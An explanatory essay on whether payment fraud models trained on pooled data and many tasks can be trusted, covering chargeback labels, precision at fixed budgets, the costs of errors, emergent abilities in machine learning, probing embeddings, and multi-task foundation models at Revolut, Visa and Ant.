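# Generalisation beyond the training objective, and whether a fraud model that learns many tasks from shared data can be trusted

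## How a payment fraud model is trained and judged

A payment fraud model is a computer program that takes the details of a payment and returns a score for the risk that it is fraudulent. Engineers choose a training objective rather than writing the program's rules by hand. The objective is a quantity to minimise or maximise, such as the error in predicting a customer's next transaction. An algorithm then adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, over millions or billions of past payments. Programs trained this way often perform well on tasks that were not part of the objective. Generalisation means how a trained model behaves on inputs or tasks outside its training data. Payment companies now rely on it a good deal, because they train one model on pooled transactions and use it for fraud, credit, payment routing and recommendations. Whether a firm can trust the fraud score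 from a model with so many purposes is an open question.

### From the request to the chargeback

Suppose someone types a card number into an online shop to buy headphones for €76. That was the average fraudulent card payment in the European Economic Area in 2024, about twice the average card payment, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank.

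*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ant International, which runs the merchant payment service Antom, judges a payment. The whole process must finish within 250 milliseconds. One system computes figures about the payment and fetches the earlier transactions of the user, the card and the device, which typically takes 50 to 60 milliseconds. It also looks up a summary of the user's links to other users, which the company prepares offline. A second system runs the model on these inputs, in 47 milliseconds on average, and returns the score. A third combines the score with the rules in force and the company's limit on how many payments it will stop, and issues the decision.

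A payment processor can do more than accept or reject a payment. According to *Optimizing payments at scale*, a guide from the large payment processor Stripe, the company can also show the customer a puzzle that filters out bots, or request 3DS, a check in which the cardholder's bank verifies who is paying. For each option, Stripe estimates the chance that the sale completes, the chance of fraud and the cost, then picks the one with the highest expected profit.

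Suppose the headphones payment goes through. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) describes a slower second round of detection, in which heavier models raise further alerts and human investigators check them anywhere from a few minutes to several days later. The answer the firm uses for training usually comes later still, as a chargeback, in which the cardholder disputes the payment and the issuing bank takes the money back. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) attributes the delay to the time cardholders need to notice the misuse and complain. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) puts the typical lag at nearly a month. Visa cardholders generally have up to 120 days to dispute a payment, according to the *Chargeback Rules Knowledge Guide*, a trade page from Chargebacks911.

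Chargebacks have obvious faults as fraud labels. According to the survey, some cardholders never notice the fraud, and others dispute a payment because the goods disappointed them. Visa's *Merchant disputes* gives fraud a separate category, which helps to distinguish it from complaints about goods, but the category still relies on a cardholder's claim. A payment that the firm blocked never produces a chargeback, so the firm has outcomes only for the payments it let through (the selective labels problem).

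The delay also means that any new measurement of a model's quality describes payments made some weeks earlier. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls this interval the blind period and estimates that a firm may need six months or longer to confirm a problem it already suspects. Han and colleagues ran a live trial that ended on October 14, 2026 and counted the financial outcomes recorded by October 25, so chargebacks on the last payments had eleven days to appear. The comparison between the rival models is reasonably fair because they all had the same cut-off, but a longer wait could still change the result.

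Investigators provide some labels sooner by checking alerts. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) combines two classifiers, one trained on the delayed labels and one trained on alerts that investigators have recently checked. The second detects new fraud sooner but learns only from payments the system had already flagged.

### What training adjusts

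Once the firm has labels, it can train a model directly to predict fraud. The model gives each payment a probability *p* of fraud. Under a common objective, the penalty is −ln *p* if the payment was fraudulent and −ln(1 − *p*) if it was not. A model that gave the headphones payment a 2% chance of fraud would incur a penalty of 3.9 if a fraud chargeback arrived and 0.02 if none did. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty.

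Fraud models have few frauds to learn from. For AlipayHK, one of the businesses that Han and colleagues studied, the training data held 732 positive examples, while the transaction histories in the same study contained 16 million events. Pretraining makes use of these histories. It is a first round of training on a broad task, usually without human labels, before the firm adapts the model to particular uses. *TREASURE* (2025) describes Visa's payment model, which predicts sixteen attributes of the next transaction, such as the merchant and the amount, and two network signals about the current one. Ant's pretraining task makes no reference to fraud. The model has to match the earlier part of a history with a statistical summary of what followed, and distinguish the correct match from decoys with similar activity.

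Pretraining produces a backbone, the part of the model that several tasks share. The backbone turns the headphones payment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Customers and merchants can have embeddings too, and Stripe uses merchant embeddings to capture what is normal for a given shop. A head is a small task-specific part that turns the backbone's output into one prediction. The fraud head produces the fraud score, while another head might predict which payment channel is most likely to succeed.

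In multi-task learning the firm trains the model on several such predictions at once, with some parameters shared. For two tasks the objective might be

L = L_fraud(θ, h₁) + λ · L_routing(θ, h₂)

where θ stands for the parameters of the backbone, h₁ and h₂ for those of the two heads, and λ for the weight that the firm puts on routing. Because θ appears in both terms, a change that improves routing also alters the embedding from which the fraud head works. That may help the fraud score or hurt it, and much of the disagreement over shared models is about which happens, and when. Ant's final round of training combines a fraud task with a set of auxiliary business tasks. Stripe describes its own multi-task models as still under construction. A backbone that a firm pretrains on very many payment or banking events and reuses for many tasks goes by the name of transaction foundation model; *CADENCE*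 (2026), a paper on forecasting business cash flow, mentions one that serves credit scoring, fraud detection and estimates of customer lifetime value.

### Counting errors when fraud is rare

In 2023 about 0.12% of US debit card payments over dual-message networks (such as Visa's and Mastercard's) were fraudulent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*, a survey of large card issuers. The rates for European cards in 2024 were lower, at 0.015% of all payments and 0.068% of remote ones, according to the EBA and ECB.

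Suppose 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, or 1,000 out of 1,000,000. A model that approves every payment is right 99.9% of the time but catches no fraud, so accuracy, the share of payments classified correctly, is no use here. Now suppose the firm ranks all the payments by score and stops the top 0.5%, or 5,000 payments, of which 600 are fraudulent.

| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
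| Fraudulent | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 4,400 | 994,600 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of all fraud that the firm catches, here 600 of 1,000, or 60%. Precision is the share of stopped payments that were fraudulent, here 600 of 5,000, or 12%. The model's accuracy is 99.52%, which is worse than that of the model that does nothing. Its precision is still far better than chance, since 5,000 payments picked at random would have contained about five frauds. Even a perfect model could reach only 20% precision at this volume, because there are only 1,000 frauds to find.

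The 60% is recall at a fixed budget, the share of all fraud found among the highest-scoring fraction of payments that the firm is willing to stop. Ant's production budget is also 0.5%. Some limit is hard to avoid, because bank fraud teams can investigate only so many payments before the money leaves (PYMNTS, *Banks Put AI Fraud Detection to the Dollar Test*, 2026). But counting payments gives a €5 fraud as much weight as a €5,000 one, so it matters that the JPMorganChase model in the same article found more fraudulent wire transfers at an unchanged alert limit without flagging a larger sum of money.

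Average precision summarises the whole ranking. Go down the list from the highest score, note the precision each time recall rises, and weight it by the size of the rise:

AP = Σ (Rⱼ − Rⱼ₋₁) · Pⱼ

where Rⱼ and Pⱼ are recall and precision at step *j*. With two frauds among ten payments, in first and fourth place, precision is 1 at the first fraud and 2/4 at the second, and each adds half of the recall, so the average precision is 0.75.

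Vendors and researchers often also quote AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen fraudulent payment scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. It can make a fraud model look much better than it is. In the example above, an AUROC of 0.99 would mean that the average fraud has 1% of the legitimate payments, or 9,990, ranked above it, nearly twice as many as the firm will stop. Han and colleagues tested several models on synthetic card data from IBM. One had an AUROC of 0.957 but an average precision of 0.075, and it caught 32% of the fraud at a 0.5% budget.

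### What the errors cost

Merchants, banks and cardholders share the losses from the 400 frauds that got through. In the Federal Reserve's data for 2023, merchants bore 49.9% of fraud losses, issuing banks 28.3% and cardholders 21.8%. For payments without the physical card, like the one for the headphones, the merchants' share was 65.1%. A merchant also pays a fee for each dispute, and too many disputes can put it into a card network's monitoring programme, with escalating penalties. The cardholders' share was below 1.8% in 2011, and Fumiko Hayashi, in a Kansas City Fed briefing of February 2026, finds that their losses relative to spending have been rising both in shops and online. In Europe, customers bore 38% of card fraud losses in 2024.

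The 4,400 honest customers whose payments the firm blocked each lose a purchase. The merchant loses the sale and perhaps the customer, since customers often do not try again, according to Stripe's *Payment fraud detection*. The issuing bank loses its fee, about 22 cents on a typical regulated US debit payment over a dual-message network. These errors are harder to count than missed frauds because a firm seldom learns why a customer gave up. Stripe, a vendor reporting on its own product, says it blocks fewer than 0.05% of legitimate payments, compared with 0.44% in the example.

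In the example, the firm stops about seven honest payments for every fraud it catches. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the shop's margin. Stripe contrasts a seller of physical goods on an 8% margin with a seller of digital goods on 60%. If every order is €100, and fees and penalties are ignored, a missed fraud costs the first seller €92 of stock and a false decline costs it €8 of profit. Stopping all 5,000 payments therefore saves the first seller €55,200 and loses it €35,200, while the second saves €24,000 and loses €264,000. The second seller should stop far fewer payments, or use a milder check, even though recall and precision are the same in both shops.

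### Opponents who watch the decisions

A thief can also learn from each refusal. Han and colleagues describe a case in which the payer, after a rejection, switched to another card on the same device. After a second rejection, both the card and the device changed, but the IP address stayed the same. The third attempt succeeded, 120 seconds after the first. This case comes from a cluster of histories in which 95.6% of the adjustments after a rejection stayed with the same merchant. The median interval in that cluster was 4.8 minutes, compared with 22.8 hours in a comparison group.

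*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) lists three limits on this kind of probing: the attacker has only so many stolen cards, the response to each attempt may come late, and the system treats each card according to its history, so what the attacker learns from one card may not apply to the next. Stripe adds that each further attempt on a stolen card can expose the earlier purchases, which the company can then reverse.

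The most common types of fraud change over the years. The Federal Reserve notes that when chip cards made in-person payments more secure, fraud shifted to remote payments. In Europe, where strong customer authentication still works against the frauds it was meant for, the EBA (2025) reports growth in schemes that manipulate the payer into sending the money. These are cases of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. A new market or a holiday season can also cause distribution shift, but fraudsters change their methods deliberately to get past the model. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* adds that they adapt during the blind period while keeping the statistical profile of legitimate payments. A fraud classifier is therefore security-critical, because people with money at stake are searching for the payments it gets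 wrong, and its average performance on last quarter's payments is weak evidence about the ones they will find.

### What "trusted" means

Trusting a fraud model means relying on it for a stated decision, such as stopping the headphones payment on the score alone or just sending it to an investigator. This requires four things. First, the firm has to know the model's recall and precision at its own budget, for the merchants and countries concerned, measured with labels that have had time to arrive. Second, these rates have to be stable under change, so that a new market or fraud tactic does not halve the recall. Third, the law, the firm's contracts and its own rules have to permit the use. Permission to use a customer's payment history against fraud does not automatically extend to setting the price of her loan. Fourth, failures have to be detectable early enough for someone to act before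 months of chargebacks accumulate.

There are three competing views on whether a shared model can meet these conditions. The first is that a shared model can be trusted because training on many kinds of payments and tasks helps it catch more fraud with fewer fraud labels. The second is that fraud needs its own model because it is rare and adversarial, and its objective, data and controls should not depend on what helps routing or recommendations. The third is that test scores do not show what either kind of model has learned, because two models with the same recall can rely on different patterns and perform differently when conditions change.

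## How one training signal produces several capabilities

A backbone trained without fraud labels can still learn something about fraud, because the payments in a card's history have causes that no data field records. For example, the cardholder may move to another city, or a thief may get the card number. Either event changes what the card will probably pay for next, so a model trained to predict the next payment does better if its internal representation reflects the event. Fraud detection, credit scoring and recommendations depend on some of the same hidden causes, so training on one objective can help with all of them.

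### An estimate of theft without fraud labels

Suppose that thieves hold 0.1% of all cards, and that they like to test a card with a small purchase at an online merchant new to that card. On a stolen card, each payment has a probability of 0.6 of being such a purchase. On any other card the probability is 0.01. Every purchase of this kind therefore multiplies the odds of theft by 60, and after *n* of them in a row

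P(theft) = 0.001 × 0.6ⁿ / (0.001 × 0.6ⁿ + 0.999 × 0.01ⁿ)

| Small purchases so far | Probability of theft | Probability that the next payment is another one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 5.7% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 78% | 47% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 60% |

A next-payment predictor has to produce the correct values in the last column, which equal 0.01 + 0.59 × P(theft), so it must represent the theft estimate in some form. A model that ignored the history would predict 1.1% every time. If a third small purchase followed the first two, its penalty would be 4.5, compared with 0.75 for a model that had kept the estimate. Training moves the parameters towards the lower penalty without using any fraud labels.

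The firm still needs labels afterwards to learn that this quantity in the embedding indicates theft and to set the level at which to stop a payment. But that should take fewer examples than learning the whole pattern from labelled frauds.

### Why training may miss the thief

Recognising a stolen card greatly reduces the penalty for that card, but hardly any cards are stolen. Even identifying every stolen card perfectly would lower the average penalty on this prediction by only about 0.002 per payment. Predicting the merchant is much harder. *TREASURE* reports that the top guess of Visa's model for the next merchant was right 14% of the time, and a model that gave the actual merchant a probability of 5% would incur a penalty of 3.0 for that attribute alone. Learning about paydays and lunch habits reduces the penalty far more than learning about theft, so a model with limited parameters and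 training time may pick up those patterns and never learn to recognise theft. Visa trains on batches of 256 cards, and at a theft rate of 0.1% about three-quarters of such batches would contain no stolen card.

Engineers can change the objective to compensate. Visa's objective includes a flag for abnormal behaviour, and any penalty larger than the flag's is scaled down to the same size so that the other predictions don't outweigh it. The flag is an added label, so the model is no longer learning about misuse without labels. Ant's pretraining uses no labels, but its closely matched decoys force the model to use finer differences in behaviour.

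Two causes can also produce the same purchases. Suppose another 0.5% of cards belong to honest customers who have just started using small online shops and make these purchases with the same probability of 0.6. After three purchases, the probability of theft is now 17%, and the probability of an honest new habit is 83%. The forecast for the next payment is the same in both cases, so telling them apart does not improve a next-payment predictor. It would help only if the thief later did something different, such as buying expensive electronics, and the training data included those later payments. A label-free objective is therefore weakest against fraudsters who succeed in looking like ordinary customers, which many try to do.

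### Object detectors, a sentiment unit and GPT-2

For more than a decade, researchers have seen image and text models develop abilities they were not explicitly trained for. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained a network to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or art gallery, without any object labels. For each unit (one of the network's internal numbers), they took the 60 images that activated it most strongly and asked crowd workers what the images had in common. Many units in a late layer responded to a particular kind of object. Fifteen responded to buildings, and six responded to lamps, each to a different type.

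The layer mostly developed detectors for objects that help to tell scenes apart. The number of units detecting an object correlated at 0.84 with how often that object was the most informative one for a scene, but at only 0.54 with how common it was in the pictures. This fits the payment example, where the model learns to track a cause to the extent that doing so lowers the penalty. However, 115 of the layer's 256 units detected no object.

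Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a model to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, in 82 million Amazon product reviews. A reviewer's opinion is a hidden cause of the words that follow, and one of the model's 4,096 units tracked it. A simple threshold on that unit correctly classified 92.30% of film reviews as positive or negative. A classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%, so that single unit held nearly all the information about sentiment that the model had retained.

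The ability was weaker on text other than product reviews. On reviews of local businesses, accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of labelled examples grew ten-thousandfold. Radford and colleagues suggest that the model had never learned about qualities such as hospitality and location, which matter for restaurants but not for products. On a test of whether two image captions mean similar things, the model did worse than an older model trained on books.

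GPT-2, which OpenAI described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), extended the idea to web pages in general. It was trained to predict the next piece of text in about eight million documents. Some web pages contain questions with answers, or long passages with summaries, so predicting them well requires some skill at answering and summarising. Without further training, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four baseline systems on a conversational reading test, although those systems had learned from more than 127,000 examples. It also summarised articles when "TL;DR:" was added after them, but on standard measures its summaries scored barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article.

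### Reinforcement learning from right answers

More recent experiments use a different signal. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes R1-Zero, a pretrained language model trained further with rewards for correct final answers and for following a prescribed format. Its score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers also grew longer and began to include checks of earlier steps and changes of approach, although the reward covered none of these.

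Whether such gains carry over to other subjects depends a good deal on the training method. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics passed on little of the gain. They then trained one model on mathematics problems alone in two ways. With reinforcement learning the gains spread fairly well to other tasks, whereas imitation of written solutions often damaged the model's general abilities. (Narrow training can spread bad behaviour as well as skill.)

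Sceptics reply that the pretrained model already had these abilities. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The reinforcement-trained models solved more problems with one or a few attempts, but the original models caught up and overtook them with many attempts. As a hypothetical example, an original model that solves every problem with probability 0.05 per attempt would solve 5% on the first try and 99% within a hundred. A trained model that solves 80% of the problems with probability 0.9 per attempt, and never solves the rest, would solve 72% on the first try but could not exceed 80%.

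*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) also supports this reply. Random rewards raised one model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 percentage points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so most of the improvement it produced must have come from what the model could already do. Random rewards generally failed to help models from other families. By contrast, *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model trained for much longer on a wider range of tasks solved problems that the original model did not, however many attempts it had.

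Both sides may be right about different amounts of training. The dispute matters in practice when a payments firm adapts a pretrained backbone with a few hundred labelled frauds. A few hundred may be enough if the labels mainly bring out distinctions that the backbone already makes, but probably not if the backbone did not learn to recognise theft because it was rare.

### Sudden or gradual

Some abilities seem to appear all at once as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) collects tasks, including arithmetic, on which small models scored close to chance and larger ones far above it. Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

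Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed apparently sudden jumps in ability to the metric. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and the model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability *p*¹⁰, which rises from 0.1% to 11% as *p* goes from 0.5 to 0.8, then to 60% as *p* reaches 0.95. Counting only perfect answers therefore shows a sudden jump even when accuracy per digit improves steadily. When the researchers rescored arithmetic answers with a measure that gives partial credit, most of the jumps smoothed out.

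Some of the thresholds may still be real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plotted scores against the pretraining penalty instead of model size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the penalty fell below a certain level and then improved, even when measured with a continuous metric.

Recall at a fixed budget has the same property as counting perfect answers. Suppose a firm stops the 5,000 highest-scoring payments out of a million. Moving a fraud from 200,000th place to 6,000th adds nothing to recall, but moving it slightly further, to 4,900th, adds one caught fraud. Recall can therefore jump between two versions of a model even though the model's scores improved steadily. The jump matters to the firm because it stops payments at a cutoff, but it is poor evidence that the model has learned something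 new.

### What payment embeddings contain

*TREASURE* projected merchant embeddings onto a two-dimensional map. In a sample of 500 merchants from ten countries and regions, merchants from the same place clustered together. The continental European countries formed a larger cluster, and British merchants fell between it and the North American cluster. In a second sample, from ten types of business, drug stores were close to grocery stores, and fast-food outlets were close to full-service restaurants.

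The model is trained to predict the country, city and category of the next merchant, so its grouping of merchants by place is weaker evidence that it learned something beyond the objective. Better evidence is that it represents drug stores as similar to grocers. Category codes don't show which trades are similar, so the model probably learned this from cards used at both.

Ant's evidence concerns fraud more directly. Han and colleagues examined the embeddings of 2,880 annotated histories after pretraining without risk labels. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most. Evasion, in which the fraudster changes cards or timing to get past the controls, fell into a largely separate region from account nurturing, in which the fraudster builds up routine-looking activity before misusing the account. Because principal component analysis uses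 no labels, the difference between the two must be among the larger ones in the embeddings. However, evasion often involves rapid retries and nurturing is slow by design, so a crude measure of the time between payments might also separate them. Telling two kinds of fraud apart is also easier than telling a nurtured account from an honest one, which is what the fraud head has to do.

The best-documented case is predicting age and gender. In *Event sequence metric learning* (2020), Babaev, Kireev and colleagues cut several slices out of each bank customer's card history and trained a network to give similar embeddings to slices from the same customer and different embeddings to slices from different customers. The method later became known as CoLES. The network's input included dates, amounts and merchant types, but not age or gender. The researchers then trained a standard classifier on the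 finished embeddings, using age and gender labels. It put 63.9% of customers in the correct one of four age groups. The groups are equal in size, according to *Uniting contrastive and generative learning for event sequences models* (2024), so guessing would get about 25%. For gender, the AUROC was 0.872.

A classifier using nearly 1,000 hand-made statistics, such as average spending on hotels, did about as well (62.6% and 0.875). The payments evidently contained the information, and the network kept it while compressing each history into 256 numbers.

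It seems hard to train an encoder on card histories without it keeping information about the customer's age and gender. *LATTE* (Fadeev, Mollaev and colleagues, 2025) lists eight label-free objectives, which scored between 60.2% and 64.4% on the same age task. Its own method, which also uses language-model descriptions of each customer's behaviour, reached 66.5%, with an AUROC of 0.900 for gender. *Embedding-Aware Feature Discovery* (Sakhno, Sergeev and colleagues, 2026) tested an older encoder with an "NTP" loss (usually short for next-token prediction). It scored only 54.0% on the public age data. On a private dataset with millions of bank customers, where the age groups may differ, it scored 0.736 for age and 0.895 for gender, almost level with CoLES.

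The embeddings preserve other information less well. Sakhno and colleagues tried to reconstruct hand-made statistics from them and measured the share of variance recovered, where 1 is perfect. CoLES scored 0.897 for general activity and 0.816 for merchant categories, but only 0.327 for timing. The NTP encoder scored higher on activity (0.942) but much lower on merchant categories (0.272). When the researchers gave CoLES a more detailed representation of amounts and times, its timing score rose to 0.608, but its merchant-category score fell to 0.687.

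These gaps follow from the objectives. *Learning Transactions Representations for Information Management in Banks* (2024) points out that CoLES favours describing the customer as a whole over capturing the customer's state at a particular moment. That suits predicting age, which hardly changes within a history, but is poorly suited to detecting theft. If a thief takes over a card halfway through a history, one slice may come from before the theft and another from after it, yet the objective still rewards giving them similar embeddings. This may help explain why, with a tenth of the AlipayHK labels, Han and colleagues got no better fraud recall from an adapted CoLES than from training from scratch.

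### Decodable, used and good enough

Discussions of such findings often conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that someone can decode a piece of information from a model, that the model uses that information to produce its output, and that the model performs a new task well.

The usual test of decoding is a linear probe. A researcher freezes the model and collects embeddings *z* of customers whose age group (for example, under 30 or not) is known. She then fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that σ(*w*·*z* + *b*) predicts the age group, where σ turns any number into a probability, and checks the predictions on other customers. If the predictions are accurate, the embedding contains information about age in a form that a simple head could use, at least for customers like those in the test.

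A probe that predicts age well does not show that the existing fraud head uses age. The probe's weights come from training on age labels, and the fraud head has its own weights, *h*. If that head is also linear, moving the embedding along *w* changes its output in proportion to *h*·*w*, which may be zero. *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* (2026) describes what probes measure as "worst-case extractability with label access". The same limit applies to more flexible classifiers, such as the one that found age in the CoLES embeddings. In *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026), a random forest, which is also flexible, predicted sex from the embeddings of five brain-scan models. Its accuracy, averaged across the two sexes, ranged from 68% to 95%. None of the models was explicitly trained to predict sex, and the result does not show that any of them relies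 on sex for anything.

A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is gone. Suppose one number in the embedding takes these values:

| | 30 or over | Under 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely shops online | 0 | 6 |
| Often shops online | −10 | −4 |

If 80% of the younger customers and 20% of the older ones often shop online, the number averages −2 in both age groups. A linear probe for age then does no better than guessing the same value for every customer. But anyone who knows a customer's shopping habits can determine the age group exactly from the number, and a nonlinear probe can do so without knowing those habits.

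He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found this problem in real embeddings. They used a standard erasure method that makes the group averages equal, which guarantees that a linear probe scores exactly 0.5 on the data used for the erasure. In all four image models they tested on photographs of faces, they could still detect the erased attribute among images with the same value of a second, related attribute. In hospital chest X-rays, they could still detect whether a patient had a chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

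To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change the information and see whether the output changes. When Radford and colleagues fixed the sentiment unit at its positive value, the model wrote favourable reviews, and at its negative value it wrote mostly complaints. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the unit than the 92.30% accuracy is. Zhou and colleagues instead removed parts of each input photograph for as long as the network still recognised the scene, and the bed remained in 87% of the bedroom photographs.

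The same information can matter for one result and not for another. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports a test in which researchers erased the demographic information that a linear reader could decode from chest X-ray models. This made it no harder for an outsider to work out which patients had been in the training data, but the models missed fewer diagnoses in the age group where they had been missing too many. Some demographic information survived in nonlinear form, so the first result does not show that demographics are irrelevant to privacy. The fairness results differed on a second dataset, where the gaps were small to begin with. A payment company therefore cannot determine whether its fraud head uses age by testing its credit head.

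Sakhno and colleagues ran a related test on payment data. They retrained CoLES with an extra penalty for any dependence between the embedding and a chosen attribute. The penalty made merchant categories 17.9 percentage points harder to reconstruct, and transaction amounts 22.2 points harder when it targeted those instead. AUROC for predicting which customers would leave the bank fell by only 1–2%. The final model evidently needed little of the removed information, or could replace it with other information. Because they retrained the encoder, however, the test does not show how much the original model relied on either attribute.

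Only a test on a new task can show whether a model does it well. GPT-2 could summarise text, but badly. A probe that detects theft from payment embeddings with an AUROC of 0.99 could still score most frauds below the cutoff. Ant's map is evidence that its embeddings distinguish evasion from account nurturing, while the company's live trial measured performance. To learn whether the fraud head uses that distinction, Ant could remove it from the embeddings, score the same payments again and see which scores change.

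## The case for one model trained on pooled data

AlipayHK had 732 labelled frauds, too few to teach a large network much about fraud on their own. Supporters of shared training argue that the network can also learn from the billions of records firms have for other tasks that depend on some of the same features. They think a fraud score deserves more trust when the features behind it have also proved useful for those tasks.

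### Why related tasks help each other

In the classic 1997 paper *Multitask Learning*, Rich Caruana trained small neural networks to make several predictions from the same internal features, and described how the extra predictions can improve the main one.

Extra tasks provide more evidence for each shared feature. Suppose the fraud head and three other heads all use an estimate of how unusual a shop is for a given card, and fraud labels provide only noisy evidence of this. If the four tasks supply equal amounts of evidence and their errors are independent, the standard error of the estimate is half what it would be with fraud labels alone. A task built on the same chargebacks as the fraud labels would repeat most of their errors and add little.

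Training a network on several tasks also makes it easier to separate useful inputs from irrelevant ones. *TransactionGPT* (2025), a Visa paper on a model that generates future transactions, reports that a single payment task uses hundreds to thousands of specially prepared inputs. When there are few frauds to learn from, some irrelevant inputs will seem to predict fraud by chance. If each of 1,000 irrelevant inputs has a 1% chance of looking useful for a given task, about ten will. If the errors in two tasks are independent, the chance that an irrelevant input looks useful for both is only 0.01%, so on average 0.1 of the 1,000 will.

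Some features are hard to learn from fraud labels but easy to learn from another task. A model trained on both tasks can learn these features from the easier one and use them to detect fraud, which Caruana called eavesdropping. Emily Sands, Stripe's head of data and AI, gives an example in *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. A card purchase in Boston becomes suspicious if the owner has just used the card at home in Palo Alto and the goods are unlike anything she usually buys. Location matters to fraud only in combination with other facts, so a model learns little about it from a few hundred fraud labels. But a model trained to predict the city of the next payment has to learn the cardholder's usual location, which then becomes part of the shared features that the fraud head can use.

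Finally, training on several tasks favours features that are useful for more than one of them. Suppose a network could fit the fraud labels either by measuring how unusual a payment is for the card or by memorising the shops that thieves used last spring. The measure of unusual spending may also help predict whether an honest customer will repay a loan, but the list of shops won't, so a network trained on both tasks is more likely to learn the measure. This mechanism matters most for trust, because the memorised list would stop working once the thieves moved to other shops. It is only a tendency, though, since two tasks can also share a feature that is predictive only in the training data.

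Caruana also found a use for information that arrives too late to be an input. In one test, networks had to rank pneumonia patients by risk from what a hospital knows at admission. Laboratory results come later, so he trained the networks to predict them as extra outputs, and the ranking improved. Payments also produce plenty of late information, such as whether the cardholder's bank approved the purchase.

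### How many examples sharing could save

Jonathan Baxter analysed the saving mathematically in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, published in 2000. When *n* tasks share a representation, the number of examples that each task needs scales roughly as

m ≈ a + b/n

where *a* is the cost of learning the head and *b* the cost of learning the shared representation. The tasks split the second cost between them. With a = 1,000 and b = 100,000:

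| Tasks | Examples per task | Total, trained together | Total, trained separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101,000 | 101,000 | 101,000 |
| 10 | 11,000 | 110,000 | 1,010,000 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 200,000 | 10,100,000 |

Most of the reduction comes from the first few tasks, and adding more never brings the requirement below 1,000. Once the firm has trained the representation on enough tasks, a new task of the same sort should need only about *a* examples.

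Baxter assumed that tasks are drawn independently from a fixed distribution and that a single representation can serve them well. Payment companies, however, choose their tasks for commercial reasons, and a new fraud tactic may be unlike any task in that distribution. His guarantee for the training tasks also covers only their average error, so the error on fraud detection could be high even when the average is low. The bound is also loose. For neural networks, *b* grows with the number of weights in the shared part, yet large networks often do well with far fewer examples than such a bound requires. The formula is therefore more useful for understanding how the saving changes with the number of tasks than for estimating how large it will be.

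The formula also assumes that every task has the same number of examples, whereas a payment company has far fewer examples of fraud than of next transactions to predict. Companies pretrain in the hope that the tasks with plentiful data will cover nearly all of *b*, leaving only about *a* for the fraud labels. That works to the extent that predicting ordinary purchases requires the same features as detecting fraud.

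### Filling in blanks, then adapting

Revolut, Visa and Ant have each built a shared model differently, but all three use a transformer, a kind of neural network that relates each item in a sequence to the others.

*PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes the digital bank Revolut's model, which was pretrained on 24 billion events from 26 million users in 111 countries, covering 25 months. The events include payments, trades, messages from the bank and taps inside the app. The model has three versions, with 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion parameters.

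The system first breaks each event into labelled values with a time attached. A card payment for headphones might become "type: card payment", "direction: out", a merchant category and an amount. The system assigns each amount to a percentile range, so the model does not have to process it digit by digit. One part of the network then summarises the user's profile, including dates such as the first top-up. Another summarises each event separately, and a third combines these summaries in chronological order.

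During training, the model has to restore values that the system hides. The system hides single pieces with a probability of 15%, whole events with 10%, and every value of a chosen field with 10%. To restore a missing merchant category, the model can use the rest of that event, the events before and after it, and the profile. Hiding a whole event forces the model to rely on the user's habits, because it can no longer guess the category from the shop's description.

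This stage uses no fraud labels. Revolut brings them in afterwards, in one of two ways. It can freeze the backbone and fit a linear head to the embeddings, which usually takes a couple of minutes. Or it can use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each large table of weights *W* as it is and adds a small correction:

W′ = W + BA

In the 100-million-parameter version, a 512-by-512 table holds 262,144 numbers. With the researchers' default setting, *B* is 512 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 512, so the correction has 8,192 numbers to train, 3.1% as many as the table holds. Across the whole model, the share is 2–4%.

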